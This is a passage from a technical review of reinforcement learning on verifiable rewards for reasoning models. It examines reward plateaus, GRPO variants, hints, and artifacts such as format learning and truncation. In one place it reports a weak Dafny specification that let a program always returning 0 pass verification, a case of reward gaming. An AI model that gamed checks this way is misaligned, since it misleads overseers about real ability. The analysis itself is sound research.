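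The researchers describe the run on hard problems as a failure, but 52.9% is far from zero, so the run doesn't show what happens on a plateau near zero reward. Their theorem is stronger evidence that plateaus don't require all-wrong groups, since a problem can have many mixed groups and still not improve.

### When a correct step is worth taking

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, identify what such problems lack. They model reasoning as $S$ choices in a row, each from a fixed set of operations. For a given operation at a given step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

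$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the model picks the operation})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{it picks another one})}$$

If $P(A)$ is the probability of picking the operation, training changes the operation's score by an average amount proportional to

$$P(A \mid \text{success})\,\big(1-P(A)\big)\Big(1-\frac{1}{\rho}\Big)$$

Training therefore favours an operation only if its ratio $\rho$ is above 1. If, throughout training, $\rho$ is at least $1+\alpha$ for every correct operation and below 1 for every wrong one, the number of updates needed grows roughly with $S^2(1+1/\alpha)$.

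Much depends on how $\alpha$ changes with the length of the chain. Suppose each wrong choice multiplies the chance of success by $\lambda$. Then $\alpha$ is at least $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ for any length. This bound is 1 if a wrong choice halves the chance. By contrast, consider a parity problem, in which the model has to multiply together a hidden selection of $n$ numbers, each 1 or −1. Any wrong selection gives the right answer half the time, so one correct choice helps only if all the others are correct too. If the model starts by choosing at random, $\alpha$ starts at $1/2^{n-1}$, or about two in a million for 20 numbers.

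In the chained-step theory, the ratio for a correct step is roughly $1+d\,\Delta^{L-1}$, where $d$ is the number of states, $\Delta$ is the margin and $L$ is the number of steps in the chain. With 96 states and a margin of 0.8, the ratio is about 40 for a chain of 5 steps and 1.005 for a chain of 45. When training on short chains raises the margin, it also raises the ratio for long chains, so easy problems can make hard ones learnable.

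Barzilai and colleagues assume that the model keeps sampling until it finds a correct rollout, so every update has successes to learn from. Their parity result is therefore another plateau that all-wrong groups do not cause. The same assumption also makes their $S^2$ result look better than it is, because the result counts updates but not the failed rollouts between them. If the model picks the right operation half the time and each mistake halves the chance of success, its pass rate on a chain of $S$ steps is $0.75^S$. At 50 steps, the first success would take nearly two million rollouts on average.

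They also give an example in which the plateau never ends. The model chooses between operations 1 and 2 twice. Choosing operation 1 both times is always right, and choosing operation 2 both times is right for half the problems. Let $p$ be the probability that the model chooses operation 1 at each step. At either step, choosing operation 1 leads to success with probability $p$, and choosing operation 2 with probability $(1-p)/2$. Operation 1 is therefore more likely to succeed only if $p$ is above one third. A model that starts above one third reaches 100% accuracy, and one that starts below it settles at 50%.

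### Training at the edge of competence

Li, Chen and Lu point out that difficulty is relative to the current model, so a problem can move from a hard band to an easy one during training. The problems available at the start still decide whether training gets going. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. To control all of the model's earlier training, they trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Then they ran GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty.

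| Operations per problem | What happened to the reward |
|---|---|
| 7–10 | Stagnated |
| 9–12 | Rose clearly |
| 11–14 | Rose clearly |
| 17–20 | Stagnated |

One curve is flat because the model already knew the problems with 7–10 operations well, and the other because it almost never solved those with 17–20. The researchers describe the useful range in between as the model's edge of competence. Training on problems with 11–14 operations also made the model better at those with 15–20, which it had almost never solved even in 128 attempts.

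In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue kept the reinforcement learning problems at 11–14 operations and varied the share of harder problems in the model's earlier training. The reward rose strongly when that share was moderate (20–50%) but gained little when it was too low or too high. The same reinforcement learning problems can therefore give a flat or a rising curve, depending on the model.

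Their measurements are also evidence against the assumption that every problem shifts equally. After reinforcement learning, correct solutions became more probable at every level of difficulty, but the gain shrank smoothly with distance from the difficulty range used in training. In the two-cluster calculation, a weaker shift on distant problems would lengthen the wait between the clusters.

The fastest early rise does not always lead to the best final model. *SwS* (2025) added problems of different difficulty when training Qwen2.5-7B. With problems that the model solved one to four times in eight attempts, accuracy on the training set rose more slowly than with easier ones, but the gains on test problems lasted longest. The model could solve all of the added problems at least occasionally, so the experiment compares difficulty levels only among solvable problems.

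### When easy problems get in the way

Adding easier problems can hurt learning on hard ones, which cannot happen in the theories so far because they assume that every problem exercises the same skill. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) took 256 hard problems, none of which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had solved in 128 attempts, and added 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. The share of hard problems that the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose faster at first than in training on the hard problems alone, but levelled off at a lower value. Adding problems with a success rate of about 60% instead gave even worse results.

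They attribute this to ray interference, in which reinforcement learning tends to keep improving where it already earns reward, to the detriment of everything else. A gradient update that helps on the easy problems can lower the pass rate on a hard one.

To isolate the effect, they trained on one hard problem. The reward often stayed at zero until a chance success, and then the model learned the problem quickly, as the simple explanation predicts. Adding an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard problem considerably. The effect of adding a closely related easy problem is unclear, because the paper's text reports slightly faster learning on the hard problem, while a figure caption reports much slower learning than without it.

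The main experiment does not refute the idea of a relay, because its mixture had a large gap, with no problems between those with a pass rate of 30% and those that the model had failed 128 times. The theory of gaps would predict a plateau on the hard problems, but not a lower final level than without the easy problems. The lower level probably means that the two sets had too little in common, or that some of their gradients conflicted. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found in DELTA that adding loosely related families of problems does not reliably smooth learning on the hard ones.

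*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) offers another explanation for why training deliberately ordered from easy to hard works. In its experiments on logic tasks, the model was best at whatever it had practised last. Training that ends on hard problems therefore gives good results on hard problems even if the easy ones did nothing to prepare the model. This cannot explain the staircase in the multiplication runs, where every batch drew problems of all lengths at random.

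Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory varies only the length of the chain. Real hard problems may also need rare skills that no easier problem in the training set requires, or planning and search, which the theory leaves out. A smooth distribution of starting pass rates therefore does not guarantee smooth progress. A geometry problem with a starting pass rate of 5% and an algebra problem at 1% are close together in such a distribution, but learning to solve the first may not help the model solve the second.

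## What happens when unanimous groups are filtered out or given a gradient

If all-wrong groups cause plateaus, filtering them out or giving them a gradient should end a plateau sooner. Researchers have changed GRPO in both ways, usually to train better models rather than to test this explanation. Their results can still test it, but only if they show when the reward rose, because a higher final score could come from anything that happened later in the run.

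### Discarding unanimous groups

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which changes how the algorithm fills a batch. The algorithm samples a group of rollouts for each problem and discards the group if it is all wrong or all right. It keeps drawing problems until it has a fixed number of mixed groups, then updates the model. The advantages within each mixed group stay the same.

If a share $u$ of groups is unanimous, filling a batch with the others takes $1/(1-u)$ times as many rollouts on average. The factor is 2.4 at the 58.8% that Yu and colleagues measured on MATH, and 5 at the 80% in the tool-calling runs.

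The developers added dynamic sampling last, after their other improvements, and the average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 42% to 50%. Training with dynamic sampling also reached the same score in fewer steps than training without it. They report that total training time hardly changed despite the extra rollouts, partly because the few longest answers usually determine how long generation takes.

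*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* compares the methods by rollouts instead. It tests four model sizes, each with a large and a small group size, and records how many rollouts a method needs to first reach a target accuracy, usually GRPO's highest. In two of the eight settings, dynamic sampling never reached the target. The table shows the other six, with steps calculated from the number of rollouts per step.

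| Model size, rollouts per problem | GRPO steps | Dynamic sampling steps | GRPO rollouts | Dynamic sampling rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, 128 | 975 | 855 | 16.0 million | 42.0 million |
| 8 billion, 64 | 190 | 110 | 1.56 million | 2.70 million |
| 14 billion, 64 | 500 | 200 | 4.10 million | 4.92 million |
| 1.5 billion, 16 | 960 | 730 | 1.97 million | 4.49 million |
| 4 billion, 16 | 355 | 275 | 0.73 million | 1.69 million |
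| 8 billion, 16 | 310 | 205 | 0.63 million | 1.26 million |

Dynamic sampling took fewer steps but more rollouts every time. A curve plotted against steps can therefore show a faster rise even though the model needed more attempts.

The difference would be extreme on a plateau near zero. At the start of DELTA's plateau, at most one program in 10,000 was correct. At that rate, about one in 625 groups of 16 is mixed, so collecting a batch of 48 mixed groups would take about 480,000 rollouts. The plateau might almost vanish on a graph of reward against steps, but the run would have generated more rollouts before its first update than the roughly 346,000 that ordinary GRPO used over the whole 450-step plateau. Ordinary GRPO can also use each success as soon as it appears.

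Dynamic sampling keeps the number of useful groups steady and avoids computing gradients that would be zero. It can't help the model learn to solve a problem it never solves, because it discards every group for that problem. If the model solved no problem at all, the algorithm would never fill its batch.

### Rewards and penalties after filtering

In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that on hard problems, dynamic sampling has the side effect of teaching the model to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled instead of making the most of its rare correct ones. They prove that dynamic sampling divides the average advantage of a correct rollout by $1-p^{G-1}$, the chance that at least one other rollout in its group is wrong. It divides the average advantage of a wrong rollout by $1-(1-p)^{G-1}$, the chance that at least one other is correct. At a pass rate of $p=10\%$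 with groups of $G=8$, the average penalty for a wrong answer grows by a factor of 1.92, while the average advantage of a correct one hardly changes.

The formulas are right, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Filtering changes no advantage in any mixed group. The average penalty grows only because the unfiltered average includes many wrong rollouts from all-wrong groups, whose advantages are zero. The number of rollouts of each kind changes as well:

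| Average at a pass rate of 10%, $G=8$ | All groups | Mixed groups only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts per group | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Advantage of each correct rollout | +2.09 | +2.09 |
| Wrong rollouts per group | 7.20 | 6.60 |
| Advantage of each wrong rollout | −0.23 | −0.45 |
| Sum of positive advantages | +1.68 | +2.94 |
| Sum of negative advantages | −1.68 | −2.94 |

The positive and negative totals grow by the same factor, 1.76, so filtering does not tilt the update towards penalties.

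Their remedy may still work for a different reason. They doubled the advantage of correct rollouts in every mixed group where fewer than half were correct. After training on the same 17,000 mathematics problems, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 34.6% with dynamic sampling alone to 39.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 41.5% to 46.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying the advantage by 2.5 instead gave smaller gains.

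Doubling only the positive side gives hard problems more weight and also upsets the balance between rewards and penalties, so the experiment does not show which of the two changes helped. In Gan and colleagues' plots of AIME scores during training, the modified version scores higher throughout. But they chose the best checkpoint of each run for the final comparison, and the untrained models already solved about 5% of these AIME problems.

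### More attempts at hard problems

Another approach is to keep sampling a hard problem until a rollout succeeds. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) samples rollouts in rounds and stops sampling a problem once it has enough correct and wrong answers, or after 32 rollouts. It then trains on only four of that problem's rollouts, two correct and two wrong if possible. A problem with success rate $p$ takes $1/p$ rollouts on average to produce its first correct answer, so without the limit, hard problems would automatically get more attempts.

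They first measured how much it could help to sample more attempts per problem. On a set of mathematics problems, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right on 26.5% of single attempts. Given 256 attempts per problem, it solved 81.3% of the problems at least once, leaving 18.7% unsolved. They infer that many all-wrong groups result from too few attempts rather than a lack of ability.

In all four models that Xiong and colleagues tested, the reward rose faster and reached a higher level than under GRPO with groups of four. They report that training converged up to twice as fast. The smallest model's final accuracy averaged 47.6%, compared with 45.3% for GRPO with groups of four, 47.3% with groups of 16, and 45.9% for dynamic sampling. But each of its training steps took 2.8 times as long as with groups of four, so halving the number of steps would not have saved time. For the 7-billion-parameter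 model, each step took 1.6 times as long.

These runs cannot show whether extra attempts help a model start solving problems it has always failed, because the researchers removed every problem that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts. They also removed the problems it solved more than 37.5% of the time. Both filters were applied before training.

Larger groups are also no more efficient on very hard problems. At a pass rate of 0.1%, 32 attempts produce at least one success on 3.2% of visits, compared with 0.4% for four attempts, so eight times as many rollouts yield a success about eight times as often. Moving rollouts from easy problems to hard ones helps if the training set contains both, but on a plateau where nearly every problem is hard, there are few easy problems to take rollouts from.

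*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* proposes Pilot-Commit, which makes almost the opposite choice. It runs a small pilot sample on each problem, then gives the remaining rollouts to problems with a pilot success rate between 12.5% and 75%. It puts off harder problems until the next pass through the data. In the largest setting, the pilot sample has 32 rollouts, so a problem needs at least four successes to qualify. A problem with a true pass rate of 5% would fail to qualify 93% of the time, although ordinary GRPO with 128 rollouts would almost always get a mixed group from it.

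Despite neglecting such problems, Pilot-Commit reached the target accuracy with fewer rollouts than GRPO in all eight settings, by a factor of up to 1.9. In these runs, focusing on problems of medium difficulty improved average accuracy faster than giving every problem the same number of attempts. The models could already solve many problems at the start, so the runs provide little evidence about how a model gets its first successes on a plateau near zero.

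A third option is to change how the model samples. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, for problems whose groups have stopped giving a gradient. The method improved average accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks. More randomness could turn an all-correct group into a mixed one by causing errors, or an all-wrong group into a mixed one by producing a lucky success, so we can't tell from the better average which kind of group led to the improvement.

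### A penalty for every wrong answer

The simplest way to give unanimous groups a gradient is to stop comparing rollouts within a group. Nie and colleagues tested the sign advantage, $A = 2r-1$, which gives every correct rollout +1 and every wrong one −1. In an all-wrong group, the update then makes all the sampled answers less likely. They prove that the average contribution of all-wrong groups to the update is

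$$(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

which points in the direction that raises the pass rate. When the sampled wrong answers lose probability, it has to go somewhere, and on average some of it goes to correct answers.

When correct answers are rare, very little of the probability taken from wrong answers goes to correct ones, because $\nabla_\theta\,p$ itself contains a factor of $p$. Suppose that a few wrong answers account for 40% of the model's probability and an update halves them. If the freed 20 percentage points go to all other answers in proportion to their current probabilities, each becomes a third more likely, and a pass rate of 0.01% rises to 0.013%. Lowering the probability of wrong answers can help if the model keeps repeating a few mistakes, but not if its wrong answers are all different or its pass rate is exactly zero.

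The measured effect was much larger than this suggests. After 200 steps on GSM8K with groups of four, test accuracy was 73.8% with the sign advantage and 28.4% with the group-based version. The worst of the seven sign-advantage runs (64.6%) beat the best group-based run (30.6%). With groups of eight, the accuracies were 85.8% and 81.7%, respectively.

In single runs by Nie and colleagues, the reward rose from 0.21 to 0.76 with the sign advantage, while the share of all-wrong groups fell from 70% to 10%. With the group-based advantage, the reward stayed between about 0.25 and 0.40. The explanation predicts this difference when all-wrong groups start to give a gradient.

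The researchers conclude that learning from every group matters more to the difference in results than the average size of the update. At a pass rate of 25% with groups of four, the expected update is 2.0 times $\nabla_\theta\,p$ for the sign advantage and 1.4 times for the group-based one. A weaker variant, which gives each wrong rollout in an all-wrong group only −0.25, has an expected update of just 1.0 times, but it still reached 45.9%, well above the group-based version.

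However, the untrained model may already have been able to solve most of these problems. It scored 25.5% in the main test but 81.4% per attempt in a second test, which used 200 of the same questions, allowed answers of up to 512 tokens and sampled them at random. In the second test, the trained models scored 93.2% with the sign advantage and 85.3% with the group-based one, a gap of 8 points compared with 45 in the main test. Much of the improvement in the main test therefore probably came from changes in the form or length of the answers. Training cut off answers at 256 tokens, so if most wrong answers were too long, penalizing all of them would quickly teach the model to be brief. Wrong answers to a difficult problem have no such common fault to correct.

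Other results are consistent with this. The smallest model tested, with 2 billion parameters, scored 17.4% both before and after training with the sign advantage. On the harder MATH-500 problems with groups of eight, the sign advantage averaged 29.3% over three runs, compared with 32.3% for the group-based version.

### Different penalties for different failures

A uniform penalty is the same for a near miss and a hopeless attempt. Several methods try to distinguish the two, or at least to make the penalty smaller. As Xiong and colleagues summarize, RL-ZVP bases the advantages in unanimous groups on the entropy of the answers, and N-GRPO adds an imaginary rollout with the maximum reward to each group. If the imaginary reward counts in both the mean and the standard deviation, each real rollout in an all-wrong group of eight gets an advantage of −0.35. An all-correct group still gives no gradient,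 because the added reward equals all the others.

NAPO, the method of Zhu and colleagues, ranks the rollouts in an all-wrong group by the share of their entropy that falls in the first part of the answer. The rollout with the largest share gets an advantage of −1, the one with the smallest gets 0, and the others fall in between. Mixed groups get their usual GRPO advantages.

NAPO penalizes answers with high early entropy most, even though in their measurements such entropy was a sign that a problem was about to be solved. They reason that the model is easiest to redirect where it was least certain. But they found this pattern by comparing different problems, whereas NAPO compares different answers to the same problem, where high early entropy may not mean the same thing.

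They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both methods and compared single-attempt accuracy with the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Benchmark | GRPO, one attempt | NAPO, one attempt | GRPO, 256 attempts | NAPO, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.3% | 29.9% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.5% | 12.2% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 73.5% | 71.4% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
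| Math-Beyond | 13.4% | 13.5% | 33.7% | 35.9% |

The 10-point gain on AIME 2024 is three problems out of 30, and the untrained model had already solved 73.3% of the problems in 256 attempts. Single-attempt accuracy barely changed. With a Llama model, NAPO did better than GRPO on AIME 2024 over 256 attempts (37.8% against 33.3%) but worse on AIME 2025 (13.3% against 20.0%).

The timing is more informative than the final scores. NAPO had solved more of the validation problems at least once by step 50, but GRPO roughly caught up later in the run. That fits the idea that a gradient from all-wrong groups makes first successes come earlier. A small increase in the variety of answers would produce the same pattern, since a problem counts as solved after one lucky success. The model did not train on these problems, so the effect must have come through transfer.

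A uniform penalty did badly in the same set-up. When every rollout in an all-wrong group got an advantage of −0.1, single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 was 20 points lower than with NAPO, which would put it nearly 19 points below ordinary GRPO. A penalty of −1 lowered the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by 17 to 30 points on the four benchmarks, relative to NAPO. Neither comparison repeated the training, though the first averages four evaluations of the same trained models, while the second uses a single evaluation.

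So penalizing all wrong answers equally helped greatly on GSM8K but did great harm here, which shows that a gradient from all-wrong groups does not always help. The two experiments differ in model, problems and group size, but the opposite results fit the suspicion that the wrong answers on GSM8K shared a fault that was easy to correct.

### More weight for hard problems

Heckel and colleagues tested several weights $w(p)$ that favour hard problems, using the observed share of correct rollouts in place of $p$. The next table gives the resulting advantages for groups of 16. In an all-wrong group, every rollout gets the same negative advantage.

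| Method | All 16 wrong | 1 of 16 correct | 12 of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | +3.9 / −0.26 | +0.58 / −1.7 |
| Linear-R, $w = 1/p$ | −1 | +15 / −1 | +0.33 / −1 |
| Sqrt-R, $w = 1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$ | −1 | +15.5 / −1.03 | +0.67 / −2 |
| Plateau-R | −0.5 | +8 / −0.53 | +0.58 / −1.7 |

*Correct rollouts before the slash, wrong ones after it.*

Plateau-R matches GRPO once at least half the rollouts are correct. Below that, it keeps the strength of the group's update constant at 0.5.

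The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B in TinyZero, a small training set-up in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target or multiplies numbers. The model had no earlier training on worked solutions, and its accuracy on test problems started at about 2.5%. If the training problems were equally hard, at least two thirds of the groups were unanimous at first, and nearly all of these contained only wrong answers. Removing the zero gradient should therefore have made a large difference at this stage.

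Accuracy rose similarly under every method until about step 150 to 200, when it reached roughly 74%. The symmetric methods, including GRPO and one that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, then levelled off, while Linear-R, Sqrt-R and Plateau-R continued to about 80%. Three runs of Linear-R gave similar curves, so the later gain was probably not luck.

The researchers also plotted the distribution of pass rates across problems. Early in training, most pass rates were near zero. By step 220, many had risen, but a substantial number were still very low. GRPO gives problems with such low pass rates little weight, so the researchers suggest that the new weights helped the model keep improving on them.

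This also suggests why the early rise did not change. When almost every problem is hard, a rule that favours hard problems multiplies nearly all the gradients by a similar factor. An optimizer that rescales its steps, such as AdamW, would cancel most of that factor. The rule matters more once the model has learned some problems, because it then gives the hard ones a larger share of the update.

Extra weight on rare successes accounts for only part of the later gain. When the researchers removed the gradient from all-wrong groups but kept Plateau-R's other weights, training became less stable and final accuracy was lower, though still above GRPO's. A smaller learning rate restored stability but not the lost accuracy. Another variant, trained only on correct rollouts with the same $1/p$ weight as Linear-R, did much worse, so penalties in mixed groups matter too.

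The advantage disappeared in models already trained on worked solutions. On MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 38% to between 53% and 56% with every method. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also showed no meaningful difference between methods on another set of mathematics problems. In the MATH run, almost no problems had pass rates just above zero by step 90, so the new weights had little left to improve. Some problems had pass rates of exactly zero, but penalties alone apparently did not help the model solve them.

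The run closest to a plateau near zero was on GSM8K, where the base version of Llama-3.1-8B started at 1.3%. In most groups every answer was wrong, and the penalties for these groups would have dominated the update under Linear-R and Plateau-R. Heckel and colleagues therefore switched those penalties off for the first 50 steps with the larger batch size and the first 100 with the smaller one. Plateau-R then finished slightly ahead of GRPO.

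The researchers took that precaution because they expected the many penalties to outweigh the few successes. This fits poorly with the idea that a missing gradient is the main cause of plateaus. If all-wrong groups held the model back only because they gave no gradient, the first steps would have been the best time to give them one.

Together with the TinyZero curves, this is fairly strong evidence that the early rise depends more on getting successes and learning from them than on getting a gradient from every group. It is consistent with the arithmetic that gives every answer in a unanimous group zero advantage. All-wrong groups may give no gradient because they contain little useful information about how to solve the problem.

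### Making a first success more likely

Hints attack the lack of successes directly. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* guides the model on problems that it otherwise fails, which helps only if the model succeeds more often with the guidance than without it. Suppose that four of a group's eight rollouts come with a hint, and that the pass rate is $p$ without it and $p_h$ with it. The chance of at least one success is then

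$$1-(1-p)^4(1-p_h)^4$$

This is greater than the chance from eight ordinary rollouts if and only if $p_h > p$. With $p=0.1\%$ and $p_h=5\%$, the chance rises from 0.8% to 19%, so the average wait for a success falls from 125 visits to about five.

A hint can also be too strong. If it gives away the answer and every rollout in a training group includes it, the group goes from all wrong to all correct and still gives no gradient. A mixed group is most likely when $p_h$ is near one half.

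The model must then learn to solve the original problem without the hint, which depends on transfer from the hinted version. A model that learns to continue a half-finished solution may still be unable to start one, so a rising reward on hinted problems does not show that the model has left its plateau on the original ones.

Verifiable subproblems work in a similar way. Suppose a problem has three steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem in one attempt out of 1,000, but a group of eight attempts at the first step alone is mixed 57% of the time. Once the model gets that step right 90% of the time, its pass rate on the whole problem rises ninefold to 0.9%. Reaching 90% on the second step as well would raise it to 8.1%.

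This works only if solving the parts makes solving the whole more likely. DELTA rewarded a comparable form of partial success, the fraction of tests passed. This reward prepared the model for its jump on the HAS puzzles but never led to a fully correct program on the PREPEND puzzles. Evidently, a model can pass some tests in ways that do not lead to a complete solution.

### Which experiments time the rise

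Few of these studies can show whether a change shortened a plateau. *Reinforce-Ada*'s reward curves rise faster, but only on problems that the model could already solve occasionally. Pilot-Commit measures the time to reach a target close to GRPO's best accuracy, which doesn't show when learning began. The study of sampling temperature and most comparisons of penalties in all-wrong groups are based on final scores.

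Sun and colleagues came closer to a direct test in DELTA, because their runs began with reward near zero. The jump came earlier when they replayed saved correct programs, which turned groups that would have been all wrong into mixed ones.

The replay experiment gave all-wrong groups a gradient, but it also let the model train several times on its rare successes. GRPO could have jumped sooner because of that repetition alone. A penalty for all-wrong groups adds a gradient without adding successes, so testing replay and the penalty from the same warmed-up model on the same puzzles would separate the two effects. Each version would need the same number of rollouts and several repeated runs, since the timing of a jump that depends on rare successes could vary a lot by chance.

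## Other causes of a jump and how to tell them apart

A reward curve can also rise steeply when the model has barely improved at solving problems. The checker must find the answer in the model's output before marking it, and the developer then averages the marks. Either stage can produce a jump by itself.

### The model learns where to put its answer

Most checkers look for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box or after a marker. A correct answer anywhere else earns nothing. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, write the measured accuracy as

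$$\text{accuracy} = q\,u$$

where $q$ is the share of responses in which the checker finds an answer and $u$ is the share of those answers that are correct. If $q$ rises from 5% to 95% while $u$ stays at 70%, accuracy rises from 3.5% to 66.5%.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on GSM8K for 100 GRPO steps, with prompts asking for the answer after four hash marks. Under a strict checker that accepts only answers after this marker, accuracy rose from 11.1% to 75.4%. Under a lenient checker, which takes the last number in the response if the marker is missing, accuracy on the same responses was already about 71% before training and rose by only 4.6 points.

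The last number in a response is not always the model's answer, so human annotators checked a sample. They estimated the real gain at 2 to 5 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Changing the reward gave stronger evidence. When Chang and colleagues rewarded correct answers without requiring the marker, the average gain under the strict checker fell from 62.7 points to 7.3. Rewording the request also raised the untrained model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%.

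Models seem to learn format early. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model's internal features (recurring patterns in its activations) through 600 training steps. The features that training strengthened were mostly active on line breaks, operators and other structural parts of the text, and about 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. Over the run, the share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 53%, and strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is four more problems if the test set had 120, as the percentages imply.

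The share of the gain that comes from format varies greatly between models. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. Format accounted for 82% of the measured gain in four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, but only 2% in a 32-billion-parameter pair. The measured gain also depends on the checker. On the same answers to 500 science questions, it was 30.6 points with two checkers that read only boxed answers and 1.0 point with one that also reads the surrounding text.

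A format jump can still fit the single-problem explanation. At first, every answer in a group is marked wrong because it is in the wrong place, and the first success is the first correct answer in the right place. Since every problem needs the same format, their pass rates would then rise together. The jump on the HAS puzzles in DELTA was probably not a format jump, because the warmed-up model's programs already passed some tests, which they could do only if they were readable. This argument does not cover the BouncingSim run, which had no warm-up.

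### Partial credit rises faster than full solutions

When incomplete solutions earn points, the average reward can rise while the share of full solutions barely changes. This happened during DELTA's warm-up, which rewarded the fraction of tests passed.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its formal specification. In one run, a 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts per problem. An attempt earned a reward of up to 1 if the program passed verification, 0.1 if it only compiled, 0 if it did not compile, and −0.1 if the response was not valid JSON, the required format.

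| Share of attempts | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | about 70% | 1–2% |
| Program compiles | about 5% | about 67% |
| Program passes verification | 1–2% | about 10% |

On this scale, valid JSON and programs that merely compiled added about 0.12 to the average reward per attempt, while verified programs added at most 0.09, so more than half of the rise came from valid JSON and compiling. Full solutions did increase too, with the share of problems solved within four attempts rising from 5.4% to 31.1%.

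The reward itself limits how much partial credit can explain. If an incomplete solution earns at most $c$ and a full one earns 1, an average reward of $R$ requires a share of full solutions of at least

$$\frac{R-c}{1-c}$$

In Tan's first run, $c$ was 0.1 and the reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. At least 53% of the programs must have passed verification to reach 0.581, so partial credit cannot account for most of the rise. Weak specifications account for some of the rise. One problem required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed.

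Partial credit can also lead to full solutions. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded programs for the weighted fraction of a proof's requirements they met, with a large bonus for complete verification. The rate of complete verification, reported separately, rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out Dafny problems. With an all-or-nothing reward and otherwise identical settings, it reached 71.0%.

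### Answers begin to fit within the length limit

Training runs cap the length of a rollout. If the model reaches the cap before it gives a final answer, the reward is zero even if the reasoning was on course. For each problem,

$$p = P(\text{answer fits})\times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answer fits})$$

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut off around 40% of its answers at first. Training accuracy rose over the first 100 steps mainly because far fewer answers hit the limit. Accuracy among the answers that fit fell sharply over the same period, perhaps because answers to harder problems had become short enough to be included.

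With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME was about the same before and after this stage, but its average answer shrank from 12,500 tokens to 5,400, so the model had mostly learned to write shorter answers. *GlyphBench* (2026) found a similar change even at the larger limit, where training cut the share of truncated answers from 22.6% to 6.5%.

A length limit can turn a gradual shortening of answers into a steep rise in accuracy if most answers are slightly too long. But if 40% of answers are too long at the start and accuracy among the others stays constant, removing all truncation multiplies accuracy by at most 1.67. For truncation to explain a rise from below 1% to nearly 100%, the limit would have had to cut off almost every correct answer at the start.

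Developers also change the limit during a run. When He and colleagues doubled it at step 540, accuracy on the AIME immediately began to rise. The learning rate can have a similar effect. Du and colleagues attribute a plateau in their run to a schedule that kept lowering the learning rate. When they continued from the plateau at a constant rate, accuracy began to rise again.

### A small test set moves in large steps

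The AIME has 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. With one sampled answer per problem, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of up to 9.1 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across random seeds on small mathematics tests. Independent sampling on 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation as high as 15 points, so other sources of variation may contribute.

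If every problem had a constant pass rate of 30%, the score would still rise by 20 points or more from one evaluation to the next about 6% of the time, by chance. A run with 50 evaluations would contain about three such jumps. The simplest way to recognise them is that they would not last.

More answers per problem reduce this noise. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measured a standard deviation of 2.0 points on the AIME with eight answers per problem, and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) measured 0.7 to 1.2 with 32. But more answers do not make the test set larger. If the model really does learn to solve five problems at about the same time, the score still jumps by 17 points, and that jump may not reflect progress on the thousands of problems in the training set.

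### Greedy decoding sharpens a gradual rise

Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. This gives one answer per problem, so each problem scores 0 or 1. Suppose a problem has one correct answer and one common wrong answer, and greedy decoding returns the more likely of the two. (In practice, choosing token by token does not always produce the most likely complete answer.) If the pass rate climbs steadily from 40% to 60%, the greedy score jumps from 0 to 1 when the pass rate passes 50%.

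Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong under greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. But the model could already solve all of these problems some of the time before this training. When they sampled its answers, it was right 23.5% of the time on average, solved about 78% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, and solved every one within 64 attempts.

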